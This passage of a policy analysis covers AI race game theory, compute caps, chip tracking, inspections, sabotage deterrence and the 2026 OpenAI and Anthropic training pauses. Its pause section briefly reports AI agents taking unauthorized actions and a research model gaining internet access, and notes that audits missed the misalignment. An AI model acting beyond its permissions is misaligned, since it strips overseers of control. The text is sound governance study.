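In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance that the rival will stay safe doesn't help, because a player still gains by defecting. Enforcement therefore has to include penalties. Suppose the accident risk of mainstream AI is 20%. Against a safe rival, racing is worth 0.79 and staying safe is worth 0.66, so the expected penalty must exceed the 0.13 gain from racing. If an inspector catches only half of all cheating, the actual penalty must be about 0.27, more than a quarter of the value of winning the race outright.

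Such a penalty has to come before the race is decided, so it also requires early detection. In the model, a lone mainstream developer beats a safe rival 95% of the time, and the winner may be too powerful for anyone to fine or sanction.

The circularity problem is smaller if slowing down is a stag hunt than if it is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, an agreement doesn't need an enforcer with the power to compel, and ordinary ways of checking what others do could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a slowdown does need enforcement, so the plans need someone able to impose serious penalties long before the gatekeeper is ready.

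### Which assumptions carry the result

The 50% accident risk determines which game the players are in, but it is not an estimate. Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident" and defends it in a footnote as the least committal number when one knows nothing about which of two outcomes will happen. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but governments and companies act on their own opinions about the risk, many of which are well below 34%.

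*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about when states would find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state races. It bases this figure on surveys, including one of over 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. At a 15% risk, Dalrymple's game is a prisoner's dilemma with his own discount rate and a stag hunt with a discount rate of 1%.

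Much also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. Dalrymple's scheme values an accident at 0 and losing the race to a well-behaved mainstream AI at 0.1, so losing is almost as bad as catastrophe. A ten-year wait lowers the payoff by 0.34, as much as a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, but few people would take that risk to avoid the wait. Suppose instead that getting nothing from AI counts as 0 and catastrophe counts as −1, as bad as winning is good. The accident risk below which the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma then falls from 34% to about 18%. If catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, it falls to about 12%, so the 15% estimate would make the game a stag hunt. The model's payoffs are therefore pessimistic about cooperation, which partly offsets the high accident risk.

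The assumption that safe players share the benefits works in the other direction. If the loser receives 99% of what the winner does, it hardly matters who wins. If the loser received only half, the payoff for mutual safety would drop from 0.66 to 0.49, almost exactly what a player gets by defecting, and each player would need to be about 98% confident that the other would play safe. A credible promise to share the results may therefore do as much for an agreement as an inspection regime, and Dalrymple's early insistence on a fair account of how the coalition will govern seems justified.

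There are also more than two players. As a rough guide, suppose a safe agreement works only if five rivals all keep to it, each decides independently, and the payoffs stay the same. Being 57% confident that all five will comply then requires about 89% confidence in each rival. Some developers may not be able to join at all. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight AI model, and no agreement between leading players reaches everyone who has a copy. The thesis does not include open-weight models in its game.

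Outsiders matter because their actions during a long wait could harm the cooperating players. If outsiders had more than about a 24% chance of causing a catastrophe before the safe route was complete, and that risk applied only to the safe route, cooperation between the two main players would stop being stable. Applying the risk only to the safe route favors racing, since outsiders could also cause a disaster during a race. Even so, the calculation shows that the leading players can have good reasons to abandon a deal that neither has broken.

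### When restraint suits one state but not its rival

Roussel and colleagues relax two of these assumptions. Their states can be unequal, and an uncontrolled superintelligence can be much worse than losing the race. A state can race, which brings the 15% risk, or pause, which brings none. The cost of catastrophe, C, uses a safe win as its unit. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when:

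C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

The paper presents its results as charts, but its formulas give numbers for particular cases. In one case, two states are evenly matched, so each has the same chance of winning (P) when both make the same choice. The race is winner-takes-all (the advantage of winning, W, is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1), uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1), and the chance that racing ends safely (s) is 0.85. Both states race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

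When C is 2, two equally matched states can agree to pause. But if one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the other does, because it expects to win anyway and would rather not risk ruin. The weaker state races whatever the leader does. The paper calls this Subversion. An agreement signed by equals could fail in this way if one of them later pulls ahead.

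*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which fits the laggard's side of this. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and the player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units of the experiment's currency. The winner risked a setback, and the risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development. Unsafe play lowered the rival's earnings in each round and could cost the rival the prize. But the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. The experiment is therefore evidence about the temptation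 to catch up, but much weaker evidence about how people behave when an accident would ruin both of them.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to agree on when the prize for winning is smaller or the technology is more uncertain. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the point at which equals can agree from about 1.6 to about 0.8. They add that governments and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, citing open letters, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. This is evidence that people are worried, but much weaker evidence of what a government would give up to act on the worry. The paper also notes that a ruling party facing an election may not follow its country's long-term interest.

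A "pause" in this model is also closer to slow, careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the benefits of a safe superintelligence. The result therefore supports a slowdown that ends in safe superintelligence better than it supports an indefinite ban. The gatekeeper plans offer this kind of slowdown if the technical work succeeds. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest may not be enough, and they also mention the lack of ways to verify an AI agreement as an obstacle.

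### Rivals as each other's enforcers

A single choice poorly represents a deal that has to last ten years. In Dalrymple's model, the confidence players need in each other should fall over time, because the remaining wait gets shorter. Halfway through a ten-year build that is on schedule, they would need only about 40%, down from 57% at the start. But if the builders announce in year five that they need ten more years, the requirement returns to 57%.

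Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study what happens when players can change course at any moment. Two firms each set a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety moves forward at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b. What happens depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time when both race:

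- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot keep up a joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and matching the speed of safety are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)a, racing forever is no longer stable, and matching safety is.

With a = 2, b = 1 and safety moving at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead tries to slow down alone while its rival keeps racing. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, and this small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down first.

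In the middle range, the threat of a race deters both firms from cheating. Each firm matches the speed of safety as long as it has seen the other do so, and races forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard has a ceiling of (1 − g)a, this threat can support a permanent joint slowdown exactly when both firms would rather slow down together than race together. The argument involves no regulator, inspector or gatekeeper, so it is a direct counterexample to the claim that only an outside enforcer can hold a slowdown in place, at least for two firms that can see each other.

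The hardest requirement is that firms can see each other's work. When firms develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, cooperation survives only if the delay is short enough. With the profit numbers above and a constant hazard, the paper's formulas give a maximum delay about seven times longer at a hazard of 0.9 than at 0.6. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to know almost immediately what their rivals are building.

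This seems to contradict an older result. Roussel and colleagues cite a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because developers cut back on safety when they see how close the race is. The results probably differ because learning that a rival is close only adds pressure in a race with one decision, while players who can respond to each other can use the same information to counter cheating before the cheater benefits. An agreement would benefit most from checks on whether each side is keeping to the limit, and might be worse off if those checks also revealed exactly how far ahead or behind each side was.

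In this model, whether a slowdown holds also depends on the speed of safety research. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.6 and safety research slows from half of the maximum speed to a quarter. The lower cutoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which is above the hazard, and a slowdown that both firms were willing to keep becomes impossible. A stalled gatekeeper project could therefore end the agreement protecting it, even if no one had cheated.

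Cooperation might be stronger than this model predicts, because its firms care about disaster only as a loss of profit, or weaker, because the model has only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. It is plausible that the logic of the threat would carry over, but it is harder to say how fast either government would notice a secret programme, or whether it would treat an ambiguous sign as a departure from the agreement.

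Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly challenge one-shot reasoning by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the stag hunt calculation, p is fixed before anyone moves. But if a country's restraint makes its rival's more likely, a cautious first step can be worth taking even when trust is below 57%. They also argue that the rewards of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think, which would strengthen the case for restraint in all of these models.

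### The consensus that did not form

A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and something has to move the players from one to the other. Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would do this by changing what the leading players believed about the length and cost of the safe route. But by May 2026, Ammann had concluded that timely consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely".

Ammann's judgement is about whether the players will agree in time. The payoffs may still be those of a stag hunt, where the leading developers could all prefer the safe outcome but keep racing because none expects the others to stop.

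## Monitoring computing power and inspecting developers

Developers who are willing to stop if their rivals stop need a way to know that the rivals have done so. Most proposals start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Inspectors can count chips without a verified AI and without understanding the AI that runs on them. If counting and inspection can sustain a slowdown until a gatekeeper works, provable-safety plans don't need a gatekeeper AI before they can build one.

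### What an agreement would limit

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips perform:

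- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that already exists.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The cap on new models is lower than the computation developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly to allow for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computation.

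To make the limits checkable, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared data centre. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a hard limit on training. MIRI's limit is the lowest, one is ten times higher, and two are a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. A lower cap keeps developers further from danger, but inspectors then have to look for much smaller clusters.

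### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors that AI chips use, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Governments would hand over a register of their clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

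Tracking production needs the consent of the few governments that host these companies, but not of the buyers' governments, so it is one of the few methods that a handful of countries could start without China. But a sales record shows who bought a chip, not what the buyer does with it. The United States allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The licence leaves a record, but American inspectors have no right to enter the building where the chip ends up.

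Chips that companies sold before tracking began are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

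That number could grow before any agreement starts. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some outside it. Such stockpiling would make a register less complete.

Monitoring chip production should remain effective for longer than most other methods. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated for some years, and they think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, so its cooperation would matter more over time.

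### Finding data centres that nobody declared

A register covers the chips that owners report. Somebody also has to look for unreported chips, and how hard that is depends on the size of the site. The descriptions in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The training times are based on the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s and on the assumption that larger clusters run just as efficiently.

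| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer outside could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
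| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites can find most sites in the top two rows if nobody is hiding them. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier spotted every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. It plausibly missed them because a small data centre looks like many other buildings, but four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

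Satellites would be useful for enforcing a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a hidden site would need roughly 10,000 chips to break it within three years. With MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, a site of 1,000 chips could break it in less than two weeks. The stricter cap is safer if everybody obeys it, but satellites would be little help in enforcing it.

Concealment makes computing sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a site at the top of that range could break even the loosest of the proposed caps in about four months. Electricity records are of limited help, since a steady 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter.

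Inspectors can use satellites without a country's permission, but they need access to its airspace to use aircraft and the cooperation of its utilities to get electricity records. For small sites, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on each country's own authorities, who can demand reports, check sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. This should work well when a company is hiding chips from its government, but not when the government is hiding them from its rivals.

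### Inspectors and training records

Once a data centre is registered, inspectors have to find out what its chips are doing. The MIRI draft lists people on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users), because training a large model requires much faster connections between chips. Slow cables between the chips would prevent a company from training large models but still let it serve customers.

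If these checks leave too much doubt, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable. But the owner loses all the income from the chips, so a treaty that often relied on shutdowns would lose supporters.

Proposals to check training records go back at least to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* In his design, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep records of how training had produced it. Inspectors could later compare the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds methods that work from outside the chip, including taps on network cables and sensors that estimate how much computing has taken place.

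Inspectors can check a developer's record of a training run by repeating part of the run. Suppose the developer divides the run into 10,000 segments and saves the model at the start and end of each one, along with the data used in between. An inspector picks 60 segments at random (0.6% of the run), reruns them and compares the results with the saved models. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

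The rerun can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors have to compare the declared work with the site's total capacity. If the records account for only 80% of the computing that the power readings imply, the operator has to explain the other 20%.

This method requires more consent than any other, because inspectors need continuous access to buildings full of commercial and perhaps military secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ideal verification as showing that a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. In the initiative's report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still find workable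 approaches. They think research now could reduce both the cost of checking and the security worries. They expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. That favours agreements about large data centres, which stay in one place.

There are precedents for access this intrusive. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection methods one at a time as a possible guide for AI. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage, though, because a warhead can't be copied and sent over the internet as an AI model can.

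Better algorithms don't make inspections of a known site much less reliable, but they increase the number of sites that need inspecting. If a cluster of 100 chips becomes as dangerous as one of 10,000 used to be, inspectors have to visit far more buildings, many of which they have not found.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Under a cap on computing power, researchers could still find ways to do more with less, so the MIRI draft also restricts research on more capable general AI. This restriction is hard to check because someone can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Scher warns that some aren't ready and that others may prove undesirable.

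Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so there are fairly few to watch. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Regular interviews with known researchers would help, unless they moved to a country that refused to take part.

Large secret projects are also more likely to leak than small ones. If each member of a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 87% for a team of 200 and 18% for a team of 20. These percentages are only illustrative, because real whistleblowers don't act independently and a government can threaten their families, but large teams would probably still be more likely to leak.

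Foreign intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its consent. Whistleblowers need laws that protect them, which a government with something to hide is unlikely to pass or respect. Both methods depend on people being involved in the secret work. If AI systems take over most AI research, a secret programme could consist of a few trusted officials and a data centre, leaving very few potential informants. This is a serious weakness of the gatekeeper plans, because their builders may need models capable of that research.

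### Sanctions and sabotage

Detection restrains developers only if someone acts on it. Under the MIRI draft, members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions. The draft also restricts AI chip sales to countries outside the agreement, so joining brings an immediate benefit. If one of those countries still works towards superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

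Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on such disruption from the beginning. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the rivals would want to do this because a state that keeps control of a superintelligence could threaten everyone else's security, and a state that loses control of one endangers everyone, including itself. A government that expects sabotage might decide not to begin.

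The attacks could be cyberattacks on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the argument as also including physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that capable nations would probably threaten such attacks anyway, because no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead. On this view, the task is to add measures that make the threats stable.

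Sabotage needs no consent from its target and no treaty, so it could begin before any inspection system exists. But the attacker needs good intelligence on where the project is and roughly how close it is to success, which is harder to get as projects get smaller or move underground. A strike also comes too late if the developer has already trained the model and stored copies elsewhere. Barnett adds that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably follow through.

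The threat of sabotage is especially a problem for the gatekeeper plans, because outsiders could see the consortium's exemption from the halt as a bid for dominance. Deterrence might then enforce the slowdown but also stop the project meant to replace it. The consortium could reduce that risk by admitting rivals as members or letting them inspect the work, but it would then need much of the consent that sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

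### How a fixed cap loses its force

Each year, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after one year, a model trained at a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The same cap would allow 27 times as much effective computing after three years and about 59,000 times as much after ten.

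Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites newer estimates ranging from three to 60 times a year. The table shows both ends, along with an invented rate of 1.5 for a slowdown that also holds back research. The last column shows how long it would take for a model that now needs 10²⁷ FLOP to need only 10²⁴.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computing under a fixed cap after 3 years | After 10 years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
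|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 58 times | 17 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 59,000 times | 6.3 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 6 × 10¹⁷ times | 1.7 years |

The ten-year figure in the bottom row mostly shows that a rate like this could not continue for long, and is not a forecast. But three years at close to that rate would be enough to ruin the agreement.

A thousandfold gain in training efficiency also changes what inspectors have to find. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, a hidden site of 1,000 chips would take 32 years to train it, and inspectors can safely ignore the site. After the gain, the same chips could train it in 12 days. If efficiency triples every year, a gain that large takes a little over six years, about as long as the gap in the worked example of the circle. The coalition could lower the cap to keep up, but it would then have to search for sites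 small enough to pass for hotels.

The slowdown might reduce the rate, because the agreement would limit the computing power researchers need to test new algorithms at scale and would forbid some of the research. The size of this effect is very uncertain. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which would have been hard to predict from an average rate.

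Growth in the number of chips can also shorten an agreement, even if algorithms don't improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, longer than its original lag because there is less to copy from a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. After one year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7.

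The leader therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond, so inspections have to become more intensive. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the countries after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Even while the agreement works, monitoring only makes cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would escape detection for long enough to succeed about two times in three.

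Gan admits to choosing the values that countries place on survival and control without evidence, so the dates are much less useful than the mechanism. Given the mechanism, a fairly direct remedy would be to slow the growth in chips, and the MIRI draft would allow the coalition to cap yearly production for this purpose. Chipmakers and their investors would lose a lot of money, and their governments would have to agree to that as well.

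### Models that anyone can download

Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they can't recall the published parameters (weights) of an open model once thousands of people have copied them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them openly released. In their draft, they accept that people will keep using these models and try only to prevent large modifications.

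Even this would be difficult to enforce on small clusters. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training, in about 73 days, and a cluster that small doesn't have to be in a declared data centre. The work would still need approval, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. He puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. The largest cluster that inspectors would ignore, 16 H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so those models can just about fit on it. If one of them were dangerous, enforcement would have to cover almost every small cluster in the world.

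How soon this could happen depends on how far open models trail the most advanced closed ones. Estimates for China offer an indirect guide, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan uses a lead of four to eight months, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A lag of roughly half a year is therefore plausible for open models, though it would be longer if the Chinese companies kept their best work private.

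With a lag of that length, governments that wait for a dangerous closed model before they act would have about six months to stop an open one. They would also have to deal with the closed model, and Barnett argues that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model, because training leaves copies on many chips and somebody may have taken one before monitoring began. So the slowdown has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. A gatekeeper built later couldn't recall published weights, and people would have to rely on defences against whatever others did with them.

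### How long the gap can be

An agreement can also end because a government withdraws, a secret project succeeds, or leaders stop believing that their rivals are complying. If all these causes together give it a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Dalrymple gave 15 years as the upper limit for his programme's most ambitious aim, and the chance that the agreement lasts that long is about 46%.

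A constant yearly risk of 5% is probably too optimistic, because better algorithms, more chips and published models all make enforcement harder over time. The last column of the table assumes that the risk starts at 5% and rises by a quarter each year.

| Length of the enforcement gap | Chance of lasting with a constant 5% risk | Chance of lasting with a rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 86% | 82% |
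| 6 years | 74% | 55% |
| 10 years | 60% | 15% |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer if building a gatekeeper takes three years, and very different answers if it takes ten. If it took three, ordinary inspection would probably be enough, and the plan would not need a gatekeeper in order to build one. If it took ten, the agreement would need a cap that falls over time, effective limits on research and chip production, and perhaps better monitoring technology than exists now. Shortening the build is therefore worth more than the number of years saved suggests, because it removes the last and most dangerous years.

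These odds also depend on the agreement being in place when the gap opens, and at present there isn't one. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

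Leaders can change their minds quickly after a frightening accident, but inspection systems take longer to build. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the first START treaty in 1991. Barnett therefore recommends steps that governments can take before they agree on any limit. They could locate the chips already in their territory, encourage small buyers to rent computing in large data centres, and pay for monitoring equipment that could withstand attacks by a hostile state. The first two are urgent because chips are hard to gather once they have spread.

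## Pauses by companies and orders by regulators

No treaty yet gives inspectors the right to enforce limits on AI developers, but in the second half of 2026 the two leading American companies stopped some of their own work several times. OpenAI did so after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and again in September. Anthropic halted some tests and training over the summer and in November delayed the start of its next model. These halts are the closest thing so far to a trial of interim enforcement, though no regulator ordered any of them.

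| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The July incident, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | METR reviewed the incident |
| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents involving unauthorised actions by its AI agents | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and the riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | METR agreed to review the incidents |
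| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Two outside groups had not verified fixes to flaws they had found separately |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident | The first stage of training the next model | At least six weeks | METR had staff with access to internal systems |

### Stopping and restarting

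OpenAI's summer pause had two causes, the July incident and its new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the clearest case of a rule written in advance slowing a developer down, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

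The halt was also partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August under new security requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

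OpenAI's September halt covered internal use of its best models as well as their training. A gatekeeper project could not work under a halt like that because it needs those models. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its containment and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that work resumed on 1 October.

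OpenAI described the restart publicly on 23 October. A rival who relied on that announcement would have learnt of the restart about three weeks late, a delay longer than the pause itself. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified the fixes.

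In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, after internal safety tests. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse of the model but does much less to limit capability, because the company still has the model.

Outsiders could hardly see Anthropic's summer pauses while they were happening. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted some testing and some of its riskier training. Its pauses probably overlapped with OpenAI's. If so, both companies were slowing down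 for part of the summer while each had reason to think the other was not. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to make both race.

By the end of August, most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning was running again. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some high-risk environments would stay off until staff had reviewed them by hand. It also lifted the halt on outside tests and, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

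Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That is a problem for any rule under which a developer pauses when its tests look bad, because here the tests looked acceptable and the pause began only after actual incidents.

The November delay was the only one that did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model before January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

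According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Proponents of gatekeeper plans hope for a halt like this, which frees skilled people for safety work. But smaller-scale research on new models continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

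### A promise that lasts as long as a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing when its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, it may leave the frontier to a careless one. But the resulting promise weakens as the race gets closer, when a slowdown matters most. Other companies also can't plan around it, because they don't know how large Anthropic thinks its lead is.

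Amodei's own figures give an idea of how long such a promise could hold. He wrote, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would use up nearly all of it in two six-week delays. If every American company stopped at once, Chinese developers who continued at the same speed would catch up within six to 12 months. Kolly and Segerie wanted a halt of at least a year, so even a joint American halt would probably be too short if it ended when the lead did.

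Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable ones. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement. If a generation of models takes n days to develop with the previous generation's help, and the wait is w days, a company can complete at most

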